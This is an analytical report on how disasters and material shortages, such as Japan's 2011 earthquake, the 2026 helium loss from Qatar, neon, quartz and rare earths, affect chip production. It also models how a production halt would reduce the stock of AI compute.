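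Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the same earthquake across Japan. They mapped who bought from whom using a credit agency's records, which covered about half of all Japanese firms and nearly all those with more than five employees. They then compared firms by how many supply-chain links separated them from the disaster area.

| Firm's link to the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
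|---|---|
| Bought from a firm there | 3.8 |
| Sold to a firm there | 3.1 |
| Bought from a customer of a firm there | 2.8 |
| Sold to a supplier of a firm there | 2.1 |

The damage therefore spread to suppliers as well as customers, and it faded only slowly with distance. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth was 2.2 percentage points lower than the year before. That slowdown alone would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 points. Using a model of the links between firms, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 points. Without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the model's estimate falls to 0.21 points.

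The national estimate depends on that model, and Japan had other problems that year. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Schnell and Weinstein, who attribute the long slump in industrial production to a lasting loss of energy output after the disaster. The figures for individual firms are more reliable because they come from comparisons between firms in the same year.

The two studies of the Japanese earthquake seem to disagree about how easily firms can substitute inputs. Boehm and colleagues find that firms in the United States could hardly replace one material with another, while Carvalho and colleagues find that inputs from different firms in Japan were substitutes, though weak ones. Time probably explains part of the difference, since the Boehm study covers the months after the earthquake and the Carvalho study covers a year. Carvalho and colleagues also count the same part from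 two suppliers as two separate inputs, which are easier to exchange than two different parts.

The lower elasticities fit AI chips better, even over a full year, because a customer that loses its TSMC wafers can't find another factory with the same process in that time. The average losses of 2 to 4 points are a poor guide to the size of a chip shock, because most firms in these studies lost part of the supply of one input, whereas a halt at TSMC could remove nearly all of an essential one.

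### A working rule for lost output

A forecaster rarely knows the elasticity of a particular input, but can often estimate how much of it a disruption removes and how long replacement takes. The following rule gives the lost output in months of normal production:

lost output = (share affected − share replaced) × (outage − buffer + restart time)

The share affected is the part of total supply that stops. The share replaced includes slack, spare capacity at other suppliers, substitute materials, and supplies that AI companies take from other users. The buffer is how long stocks can fill the remaining gap. If the buffer lasts longer than the outage and restart combined, nothing is lost.

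Suppose a factory that supplies 40% of the part that limits production stops for four months. Other factories replace 5 percentage points of the missing supply, and AI companies obtain another 5 by outbidding other customers, which leaves 30% of normal supply missing. Stocks cover this gap for a month and a half. When the factory reopens, its output climbs steadily from zero to normal over two months, which loses as much output as one more month of complete closure.

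(0.40 − 0.10) × (4 − 1.5 + 1) = 1.05 months of output

The loss is about 9% of a year's production. Without any replacement or stocks, it would have been two months, or 17%.

Companies usually report stocks as days or months of total use, which differs from the buffer in this formula. A stock equal to 45% of one month's use would last less than two weeks if all supply stopped, but it would cover a 30% supply shortfall for a month and a half.

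The rule also assumes that the industry cannot catch up later. A factory that normally runs at 70% of its capacity could raise output after an outage and recover much of the loss. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are already full, so production lost there in 2026 would be hard to make up.

How soon a factory can resume deliveries after a disaster can depend on power and transport as well as repairs. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, according to Boehm and colleagues, the country's largest ports reopened within days, but at least six others stayed closed for over a month and power cuts continued for months. An undamaged chip factory would still have needed electricity and a way to ship its products.

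### Time to survive and time to recover

Supply-chain planners compare a supplier's time to recover with its customer's time to survive. Time to recover is how long the supplier needs to restore normal deliveries. Time to survive is how long the customer can keep working without them. If the customer can survive for three months and the supplier recovers in two, the customer loses no output. If the supplier needs five months, the customer has a two-month shortage.

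Japanese manufacturing fell by about 15 percentage points between February and March 2011 and took about four months to recover, returning to its trend in July. American imports from Japan did not fall sharply until April, because ships already at sea took several weeks to cross the Pacific. Once those deliveries ran out, the American branches of Japanese firms cut production without a noticeable delay. They evidently held few spare parts, so their time to survive was close to zero apart from the shipments in transit.

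When production of a part stops, goods already in production or in transit delay the loss of sales but do not prevent it. TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the completed AI chip goes on sale, so a halt in wafer production might not reduce chip sales for ten weeks. After the factory restarts, the first new chips also take ten weeks to reach buyers, so sales are interrupted for as long as production was. Only stocks beyond what the production process normally holds can shorten the interruption.

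A factory's time to survive depends on the supply that runs out first. If a port closure stops deliveries of two chemicals it needs, and it has six months of one and two weeks of the other, it can keep running for two weeks.

Inventories vary greatly over the business cycle. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that the memory industry held 31 weeks of inventory in the first quarter of 2023, in principle enough to supply customers for about seven months if production stopped completely. By 2026, memory was so short that suppliers could not fulfil their contracts, and a halt in production would have reduced deliveries almost immediately. Forecasters therefore need recent inventory figures, since figures from a glut would make the industry look far safer during a shortage than it is.

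### Diverting wafers from phones to AI

AI companies can reduce their own losses by taking supply from other buyers, mainly phone makers, whose chips are made with the same TSMC processes. SemiAnalysis calls the phone industry the "release valve" for AI's demand for logic chips.

This protection depends on how much of the supply AI companies already use. The table shows how many 3-nanometre wafers AI companies would lose if an accident reduced production, assuming they could outbid every other customer. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of AI's share of these wafers, about 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

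| Fall in 3-nanometre production | AI's loss if all customers share it equally | AI's loss in 2026 if it outbids everyone | AI's loss in 2027 if it outbids everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 42% |

In 2026 other customers could in theory absorb a loss of up to 40% of production, but by 2027 they could absorb only 14%. So the same accident could do much more harm to AI in 2027 than in 2026, even if TSMC had more factories by then.

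Actual diversion would be smaller than these figures. Apple and other established customers have reserved capacity, and TSMC has a reason to keep them satisfied in case demand for AI weakens. TSMC also cannot turn a half-finished phone processor into an AI chip, so it would have to start with new wafers.

TSMC has some flexibility to increase output. The Decoder reports that the company is moving some steps of 3-nanometre production to other fabs to make more wafers. But it is already using this flexibility to meet ordinary demand, so it has less left for an emergency.

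### From unfinished cars to fewer phones

The chip shortage that began during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how the lack of a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product. Early on, car and electronics makers expected a downturn and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers, so when the economy recovered, the car makers could not get it back. CNAS describes cars worth tens of thousands of dollars standing unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. It cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021.

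A $3 chip makes up 0.01% of the price of a $30,000 car, so its cost share would have been almost useless for predicting the damage. The minimum rule, by contrast, describes the unfinished cars exactly. The car makers had also helped cause the shortage by cancelling their chip orders. A company that gives up its place at a full factory may have to wait a long time to get it back.

A shortage can also spread to other products made in the same factory. Memory makers use the same kinds of wafer for HBM and for the ordinary memory in phones and personal computers. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) and CNAS both report that HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers for the same amount of memory. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it makes 10% less ordinary memory but gains HBM equal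 to only about 3% of its former output, so its total memory output falls by about 7%.

Other buyers then compete for the remaining memory. CNAS reports that AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the type of memory that includes both HBM and ordinary DRAM. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. The price of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, rose by more than 300%, partly because AI servers use it too. Large cloud companies have secured long-term supplies, so much of the shortage falls on other buyers.

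Customers have few other suppliers because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 95% of the world's memory supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that Chinese producers are also investing heavily, but that industries that use a lot of memory already face higher costs and less certain supplies. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

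Falling phone sales pass the effects of the memory shortage back up the supply chain. A company that sells fewer phones needs fewer processors, so it orders fewer wafers from TSMC. By reducing phone sales, expensive memory has freed some of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity for AI chips. AI's demand for memory has thus indirectly eased the shortage of logic chips for AI, but people who wanted a cheaper phone have lost out.

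A shortage of one part can reduce orders for the others. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a disaster struck one hard-to-replace supplier, the customer's other suppliers lost sales too, even though they were undamaged. The same could happen if HBM production stopped for several months. Nvidia would have little immediate use for new logic wafers, and TSMC might fill its lines with other products. Once HBM returned, Nvidia would have to wait for new logic wafers unless it had kept buying and storing them.

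### How the last glut led to the 2026 shortage

A shortage can affect supply for years after production recovers, because it changes how much manufacturers invest. Double ordering during the pandemic shortage left chipmakers with too much capacity, and by early 2023 the memory industry had 31 weeks of unsold stock and was losing money.

Manufacturers responded by spending less. CNAS finds that capital spending by TSMC and the main memory makers was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off a boom in demand for AI chips. TSMC's spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. Fabs take years to build, so the projects that manufacturers postponed in 2023 would have added capacity between about 2025 and 2027. The lack of that capacity is one reason logic and memory chips are so scarce now.

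Chipmakers had reason to be cautious about adding capacity. Repeated cycles of overbuilding cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC also faces heavy losses if it builds fabs that customers do not need, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it."

It is hard to know how much the earlier glut contributed to the new shortage. Memory makers with seven months of stock would probably have cut investment whatever the cause of the surplus, and few people in early 2023 foresaw how fast AI spending would grow. But the sequence of double orders, overcapacity, losses, low investment and a new shortage closely fits CNAS's account.

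Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories in South Korea, but higher spending will take time to increase supply. Micron does not expect to open its two new Idaho factories until at least 2027, and CSIS quotes Intel's chief executive as saying there would be "no relief" until 2028.

The working rule for lost output leaves out these later effects, so it is most reliable for the first year or two after a disruption. High prices after a shock might lead manufacturers to add capacity, which would later make up for some of the lost chips and could produce another glut. But if the shock also frightened investors or bankrupted customers, manufacturers might cut spending again, and chip output could remain below its earlier path long after the damaged factories reopened.

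## What past disruptions did to chip production and data centres

Most of the recent disruptions hurt chip production less than one would have predicted from the amount of supply lost. The 2026 helium shortage is the most useful case because it was large, lasted most of the year and affected a gas that chip factories cannot do without.

### The loss of Qatar's helium

Fabs need helium to make all the main parts of an AI chip. It conducts heat well and does not react with other chemicals, so they pass it between the wafer and its holder during etching to carry heat away. They also use it to carry reactive gases and, because its atoms fit through very small holes, to find leaks in vacuum chambers. Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* quotes Danish Faruqui, head of the consultancy Fab Economics, who counts more than 30 helium-using steps in making leading-edge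 logic and 20 in making the latest HBM. TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026) relays a Forbes report that TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are also among the processes most sensitive to a shortage.

Producers collect helium as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar produced about 63 million cubic metres in 2025, a third of the world's roughly 190 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. All of Qatar's helium came from one industrial complex, Ras Laffan. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Ras Laffan stopped production on 2 March. Iranian missiles destroyed parts of the complex that month. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, stranding about 200 specialised helium containers nearby. Estimates of the loss range from 27% to 33% of world supply.

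The loss of helium supplies did not affect factories immediately. In March, the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Fortune (2026) that containers filled just before the war would take several weeks to reach Asia.

### What people expected in March

Kornbluth thought that Qatar might restart some production within six weeks at best, and correctly called even that "highly unlikely". Forecasts of how the shortage would affect chip production were much less accurate.

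At a trade fair in Shanghai, supply-chain consultant Cameron Johnson said the helium shortage might lead companies to slow production and eventually stop it, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). A sales manager at VAT, a Swiss company that makes components for the chip industry, said the shortage was already affecting production at his firm and others. Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs were "weeks away from feeling it" and cited another consultant's estimate that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply of helium.

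Not everyone expected serious damage. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights predicted in late March that supply-chain managers would find other sources and that sales would suffer little. In April, TSMC's finance chief told investors that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect on its operations, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026).

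Many of the warnings were conditional. Johnson said what might happen if the shortage lasted, without giving a probability, so it would be unfair to count his statement as a failed prediction. But anyone who read such warnings as forecasts of the most likely outcome would have expected large cuts by the summer.

### What happened to chip output

Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production after ten weeks, but that was too short for a full test. The last shipments from Qatar had taken several weeks to arrive, and TSMC reportedly had more than two months of helium in stock, so it could have lasted until mid-May without new supply.

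Later evidence is more convincing because the shortage had lasted longer by then. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, reported in late June that the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen no effect on production. At the end of July, Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, found that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption.

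Third-quarter results cover July to September, when a two-month stock could no longer have replaced all the missing gas. TSMC's sales rose 16.2% from the previous quarter to $46.7 billion, above the top of its own forecast, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Its gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips, which cost more to make while production is new. TSMC expected sales to rise again in the fourth quarter, to $52.3–54.3 billion.

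*Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports industry-wide sales of $517.7 billion, up 24.1% from the second quarter. Memory prices were rising so fast that this growth is a poor measure of how many chips were made. The same problem affects Samsung's forecast that its operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier (*Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, The Straits Times, 2026).

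Wafer shipments are a better measure because price changes do not affect them. The industry's trade association, SEMI (2026), counted 3,756 million square inches of silicon shipped in the third quarter, 5.1% more than in the second and 13.4% more than a year earlier. Fabs might have stored some of those wafers, but they would be unlikely to have bought more silicon if a helium shortage had forced them to cut production severely.

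The shortage may still have reduced chip output. TSMC already knew about the helium problem when it made its third-quarter forecast in July, so the forecast may already have allowed for some loss. Growth was fast enough to hide a loss of 1% or 2% of output, but not one close to the 30% fall in helium supply. If chip output had fallen in proportion to world helium supply from the start, nine months of shortage would have meant 2.7 months of lost production by the end of November.

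### The shortage in the autumn

Chip production held up even though Qatar's helium supply was not restored. In June, Qatar was preparing to resume gas shipments while American and Iranian officials negotiated, but the talks did not end the war. In July, China temporarily banned helium exports. China is a small producer, so the ban added much less to the shortage than the loss of Qatar's supply, but it came when buyers were hoping the shortage would ease.

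CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, from October, reports that spot prices for helium had tripled since the war began. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, was buying helium from three suppliers, one of which had begun to ration it. Polar still planned to double its capacity. The US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials later that month, which makes more federal finance available to producers, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material*.

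Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the missing share of the world's helium supply at about 30% in early November. It quotes Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor, who had not heard of any company closing a plant. Her account is weak evidence by itself, since she does not run a chip factory, but it is consistent with the companies' results.

Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) roughly indicate how far production has recovered. The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026) puts September's exports at 1.6 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the pre-war average. By late November, monthly exports were on track to reach 3.3 million tonnes, compared with more than 6.5 million before the war, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026). Tankers were switching off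 their tracking systems to avoid attack. Helium may recover more slowly because it needs its own processing equipment and containers.

If the strait reopened, much of the shortage could end before Qatar finished its repairs, which it expects to take three to five years. QatarEnergy, the state energy company, said in March that damage would cut its annual helium exports by 14%. That is about 9 million cubic metres, or 5% of world output. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Moody's figures that put the world's 2025 surplus at about 14 million cubic metres, so the market could probably absorb the lasting loss of Qatari supply.

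### How chipmakers kept their helium

Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium according to Moody's, or a fifth according to the Compressed Gas Association, an American trade body. They can pay more for it than most other buyers. On Moody's figures, the world supplied 184 million cubic metres in 2025 and used 170 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, supply would be 121 million, of which chipmakers need 34–43 million. If they bought all they needed and nobody drew on stored gas, other users would get about 37% less.

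Chipmakers could afford this because helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of a finished wafer. Tripling the price of all their helium would have raised wafer costs by less than 2%, and most buyers paid less than triple because they have long-term contracts. The alarming headlines came from spot trading, which normally accounts for only about 2% of the market. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, told investors that securing supplies would reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

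Suppliers put chipmakers and medical imaging first when they ration helium, according to Physics Today. By contrast, staff at a University of Chicago research laboratory had to decide which machines to keep running after their supplier offered them half the helium they had used the year before, CBS News reports.

American helium replaced some of Qatar's. By October, US exports were 70% higher than at the start of the war. Samsung and SK Hynix signed new long-term agreements with the gas suppliers Linde and Air Products in the spring, at higher prices. But the United States cannot have filled the whole gap. It produces about 81 million cubic metres a year and, according to Tom's Hardware, uses most of that at home. Its normal exports were therefore below about 40 million, and a 70% increase would add less than 28 million, under half of what Qatar had produced. Stored gas and cuts by other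 users must have covered much of the rest.

Gas companies store helium in underground salt caverns. Linde opened one in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, enough to meet world demand for half a year. It may have been far from full when the war began, because the world's helium surplus in 2025 was only about a sixth of that capacity. Air Products drew on its own Texas cavern to supply customers.

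TSMC also needs less new helium because its leading fabs recover 80–90% of what they use. But a fab cannot run on recycled gas alone for long. If it recovers 85% each time and buys nothing, it has 72% of its helium left after two rounds and 44% after five. Samsung was further behind. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) reports that Samsung had a recovery system on only some production lines, and that installing it on all of them would reduce its helium use by 18.6%. Almost none of the helium used for some tasks, such as leak detection, can be recycled.

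Chip factories need very pure helium, which could have made Qatar harder to replace. But Asian chipmakers quickly turned to American suppliers, so more companies can probably purify helium to chip grade than Tom's Hardware suggested when it described Qatar's Ras Laffan as one of only two plants in the world that could make it. The switch has created a different risk, since most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, according to CBS News.

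### How much Taiwan and South Korea depended on Qatar

Published figures disagree about which country was more exposed.

| Country | Share from Qatar | What the share measures | Stocks reported in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, lower figure | About 30% | Taiwan's whole helium supply | More than two months at TSMC |
| Taiwan, higher figure | Nearly 88% | Rare-gas imports in 2025 | As above |
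| South Korea | 64.7% | Helium imports in 2025 | Four to six months |
| Japan | About 37% | Helium imports in 2025 | Enough until early May |

The lower Taiwanese figure comes from a local news report relayed by TrendForce, which attributed another 30% to the United States and the rest to other countries and domestic sources. Hsiao (2026) gives the higher figure in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* and says the share had risen from 46% four years earlier.

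Differences in what the two figures count cannot fully explain the gap between 30% and 88%. If Qatar and the United States each supplied 30% of Taiwan's helium, Qatar could account for at most half of imports. Including other rare gases would lower Qatar's share, since it mainly supplies helium. The 30% may be out of date, or may describe one company's purchases. A forecaster should give more weight to the 88%, because it refers to a particular year and fits a trend, and should assume that Taiwan was at least as exposed as South Korea.

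A two-month stock would cover a 30% shortfall for nearly seven months, but an 88% shortfall for only about ten weeks. If the 88% figure is right, TSMC must have replaced most of its Qatari helium before the end of the summer, and its strong third quarter is better evidence that it switched sources successfully than that it held large stocks.

For South Korea, sources agree on the import share but differ on stocks. In March, a Korean newspaper reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had about six months' supply, while Reuters reported only that they had enough until at least June. The government said in April that it had secured about four months' worth. Even stocks equal to four months of total use would cover a 65% shortfall for about six months, until roughly October. The Korean companies' third-quarter results therefore cannot show how much they relied on stocks and how much on new suppliers.

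### Neon, quartz and rare earths

Three earlier shortages also led to warnings about chip production.

The first disruption involved neon, the main gas in the lasers of older lithography machines, which fabs still use for most layers of a chip. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made about half of the world's chip-grade neon and stopped production when Russia invaded in February 2022. No major chipmaker reported stopping a fab for lack of neon, although analysts had feared production cuts once stocks ran out. Companies had stocks, found suppliers in other countries and, as Lichtenberg notes, invested in recycling. Falling demand for phones and computers later in 2022 also made the shortage less harmful, so the same loss might do more damage when fabs are running at full capacity.

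In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where mines supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon to make wafers. Estimates of the town's share of world supply ran from 70% to 90%, and commentators warned of a global chip shortage. The two mining companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, restarted production in October, and no general shortage of wafers followed. Crucible makers and wafer makers stand between the mines and the fabs, and stocks at each stage can cover a gap of a few weeks. The interruption was too short to show what would happen if those stocks ran out.

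China's 2025 export controls stopped some car factories, but no major chipmaker reported a similar stoppage. In April, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many other products, whose refining it dominates. Licences came slowly, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In October, China announced wider controls that also covered uses in advanced chips. These threatened chip production more than the April rules, but China suspended them for a year in November after an agreement with the United States, so their effect was never fully tested.

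### The Hualien earthquake

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast, in April 2024. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs, and analysts warned that even a short stop could ruin wafers that had to stay in a vacuum. TSMC told investors that more than 70% of its equipment was running again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. It scrapped some unfinished wafers but expected to recover most of the lost production within the quarter. It estimated its losses after insurance at about NT$3 billion, less than half a per cent of the quarter's revenue.

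TSMC's fabs are on the other side of the island, where the shaking was weaker, and they did not lose power. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 released far less energy but struck closer to the company's fabs in Tainan. TSMC estimated its losses from the January earthquake at about NT$5.3 billion. The strength of the shaking at the fabs is therefore a better predictor of damage than an earthquake's magnitude. Neither earthquake destroyed a leading-edge fab or disabled one for months.

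### Data centres in the Gulf and Texas

The Iran war also damaged data centres directly. *Gigawatts, licensed*, from the regional business newsletter EnterpriseAM, reports that two facilities in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, were struck in March 2026. An attack like this reduces the compute stock immediately, but only slightly. On the earlier estimate for Nvidia's B300, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 44,000 AI chips, and TSMC could package that many in about a day at its expected capacity for the end of 2026. Amazon's two sites may have held far fewer AI chips, because cloud data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing.

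The attacks might do more lasting harm by discouraging investment. Companies have chosen the Gulf for its cheap energy and available land, and they may now want higher returns or better protection before building there. If they build elsewhere, the Gulf will have less compute, but the worldwide total may not fall much.

A pause on grid approvals for data centres began in Texas in August 2026. The pause does not disconnect sites that are already running, and sites due to open that autumn would normally have needed approval much earlier, so the effect should appear later. If a project needs another two years after approval, a three-month pause in 2026 could delay its opening by three months in 2028. Developers may avoid some of the delay by generating their own power or building in another state, and the pause does not remove any chips.

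### The cases compared

| Case | Share of supply lost | Main buffer | Length of outage | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% of the world's | Stocks, recycling, outbidding other users, US supply | Nine months by the end of November, not yet over | No measurable loss of chips |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Stocks, other suppliers, recycling | Many months | No major fab stoppage reported |
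| Spruce Pine quartz, 2024 | 70–90% of the purest quartz | Stocks of quartz, crucibles and wafers | A few weeks | No general wafer shortage |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Uncertain, because China licensed some exports | Stocks and licences | Months of delays; the chip rules were suspended | Some car production, no major fab stoppage reported |
| Hualien earthquake, 2024 | Part of Taiwan's fab capacity | Rapid restart and later catch-up | Hours to three days | Some scrapped wafers, most of the output recovered |
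| Gulf data centres, 2026 | Two Amazon facilities | Capacity at other sites | Uncertain | Some working compute, probably a tiny share of the world's |
| Texas approvals, from August 2026 | New grid approvals in one state | On-site power, other states | Uncertain | Possible delays to future sites, no chips |

None of the four material shortages noticeably reduced chip output. A forecaster could use that record to estimate the chance that the next one will. The rule of succession, a simple statistical rule that adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, gives 1 in 6. But the quartz mines reopened within weeks, and China suspended its chip rules. Counting only the helium and neon shortages, which lasted long enough to test the buffers, raises the estimate to 1 in 4. With so few cases, the record supports a low probability but cannot show that chip production is safe.

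### Why most warnings overshot

Most warnings started from the share of world supply that had disappeared. Chipmakers could lose much less than that share because they could outbid other users. The working rule for lost output therefore subtracts the share replaced. In the helium case, the share replaced was nearly as large as the share affected.

Commentators also tended to confuse a material with its source. Fabs have no practical substitute for helium in several steps, but they can replace Qatari helium with American helium once a supplier has purified it. This explains why the helium shortage did much less damage than the disasters Barrot and Sauvagnat studied, which reduced customers' sales mainly when they hit a specialised supplier. Suppliers of pure helium are much easier to interchange than makers of leading-edge chips.

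Many of the buffers were hard to see in advance. Suppliers held some helium in caverns and chipmakers held some in storage, and the companies gave few details. Published estimates of how long the same firms' stocks would last ranged from about six weeks to six months. A forecaster who took the lowest figure and assumed no new supply would have predicted stoppages in the spring.

The warnings may also have reduced the damage. Companies that feared a shortage signed new contracts, stockpiled gas and accepted higher prices while they still had supplies. It is impossible to say how much of this they would have done without the warnings, but the absence of a predicted shortage is not always evidence that the danger was small.

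A helium shortage could have stopped chip production, as a magnet shortage stopped production at Ford, if chipmakers had held smaller stocks. It could also have done so if chipmakers had already been using nearly all of the world's helium, because they could not have obtained more by outbidding other buyers.

### Why losing a fab would be different

TSMC's customers could not replace its wafers as easily as chipmakers replaced Qatar's helium, and they have fewer other buyers to take supply from. After losing a third of its helium supply, the world still had about three times as much as chipmakers needed. SemiAnalysis expects AI to use 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027. If TSMC lost a third of its 3-nanometre output that year, AI companies would have about 22% fewer wafers than they needed, even if they took all the remaining ones.

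Restarting a fab can also take much longer than the event that stopped it. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, lost power for several days because of a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal. The following month, a fire damaged a small part of the car-chip maker Renesas's factory in Naka, Japan, which took about three months to return to full output. Both factories used older and simpler processes than TSMC's leading fabs, and their buildings survived, so a badly damaged leading-edge fab could take far longer.

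The helium shortage tested only one of the ways a war could affect TSMC. Its fabs still had electricity, though Taiwan's power stations depend on imported gas and the island keeps only small reserves. Engineers could still get to work, and ships and aircraft could still deliver materials and collect finished chips. A blockade of Taiwan could interrupt all of these at once, and a large helium stockpile would then be of little use.

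## From lost chips to the compute stock, and who goes short

A halt in chip production reaches AI developers through the compute stock, which changes from one year to the next as follows:

next year's stock = this year's stock + new chips − retired chips

If the stock triples from 100 to 300 H100-equivalents and no chips are retired, factories must have added 200. If production halts, factories add no new chips and the stock stops growing, but the installed chips keep working.

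### A six-month halt

Suppose the compute stock starts at 100 and normally triples every year, no chips retire, and output stops for six months. Without the halt, the stock would have grown to 173 in that time (100 times the square root of three). With the halt it is still 100, 42% below trend. The table shows two ways the stock could develop afterwards.

| Time since the halt began | Stock on trend | Stock if output returns to its old path | Gap | Stock if factory expansion is six months late | Gap |
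|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 173 | 100 | 42% | 100 | 42% |
| 1 year | 300 | 227 | 24% | 173 | 42% |
| 2 years | 900 | 827 | 8% | 520 | 42% |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 2,627 | 3% | 1,559 | 42% |

If factories restart at the level of output they would have reached without the halt, the 73 missing units are never made up, but they become a shrinking share of a fast-growing stock. One year after the halt began, the stock is about three months behind its old schedule. After two years, it is less than one month behind.

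If the halt also delays new factories by six months, output restarts at the level where it stopped, and every later increase comes six months late. The stock then stays six months behind for as long as growth continues at the same rate.

For other growth rates and lengths of halt, let g be the factor by which the stock grows each year, h the length of the halt in years and t the years since it began. Once production has restarted:

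gap if output returns to its old path = (g^h − 1) ÷ g^t

gap if expansion is delayed by the whole halt = 1 − 1 ÷ g^h

A stock that only doubles each year falls 29% below trend in a six-month halt. The gap is still 21% after one year and 10% after two, so slower growth makes the initial gap smaller but longer-lasting. Actual growth may have been slightly faster than a tripling each year. According to a January 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year.

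The gap also appears some time after the halt, because companies need time to install the chips they have received. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to do this in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. The working stock would therefore keep growing for a while after deliveries stopped, and would take a while to start growing again after they resumed.

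### Does the shock hit output or the growth of capacity?

A forecaster has to decide which of the two recoveries is more likely. If fabs stopped because they ran out of a gas, builders could still finish new fabs and ASML could still ship its machines, so output might return close to its old path. But a war that kept builders and engineers away from Taiwan's construction sites would also delay expansion, as would a financial shock that led TSMC or the memory makers to postpone new fabs.

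Many shocks would fall between these cases. If production stopped for six months but expansion slipped by only three, the gap would be 35% after one year and 28% after two, and would eventually settle at 24%.

When factories are destroyed, the shortfall in the compute stock grows over time. Suppose an earthquake permanently removed 30% of capacity, and the rest kept growing at the usual rate. The stock would be only 20% below trend after a year, because it would still include the chips made before the earthquake. The gap would grow to 27% after two years and approach 30% as those older chips became a smaller share of the stock.

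*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, makes the same distinction. It would generally approve sales of AI chips between member states but would not presume approval for chipmaking equipment, on the grounds that a shipment of chips affects a country's AI capacity for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many years.

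### How much retirements matter

As long as the stock grows fast, few of its chips are old enough to retire. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's compute even if chips lasted forever. If the stock triples each year, eight ninths of its computing power is less than two years old and only about 0.1% is more than six years old.

During a halt, nothing replaces the chips that retire, so the stock shrinks. The table shows how much of it would disappear if every chip retired at the same age.

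| Length of halt | Stock lost if chips last three years | Stock lost if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 8% | 0.3% |
| 2 years | 31% | 1% |
| 3 years | 100% | 4% |

Chip lifetimes therefore hardly affect a forecast for a six-month halt, but they greatly affect a forecast for a halt of several years. They would also matter more if the stock had been growing slowly before the halt, because a larger share of the chips would be old.

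### How long AI chips last

Some commentators think AI chips wear out or become obsolete within three years. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a 9% annual failure rate at Meta and reports that the investor Michael Burry considers two or three years a realistic lifespan. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years.

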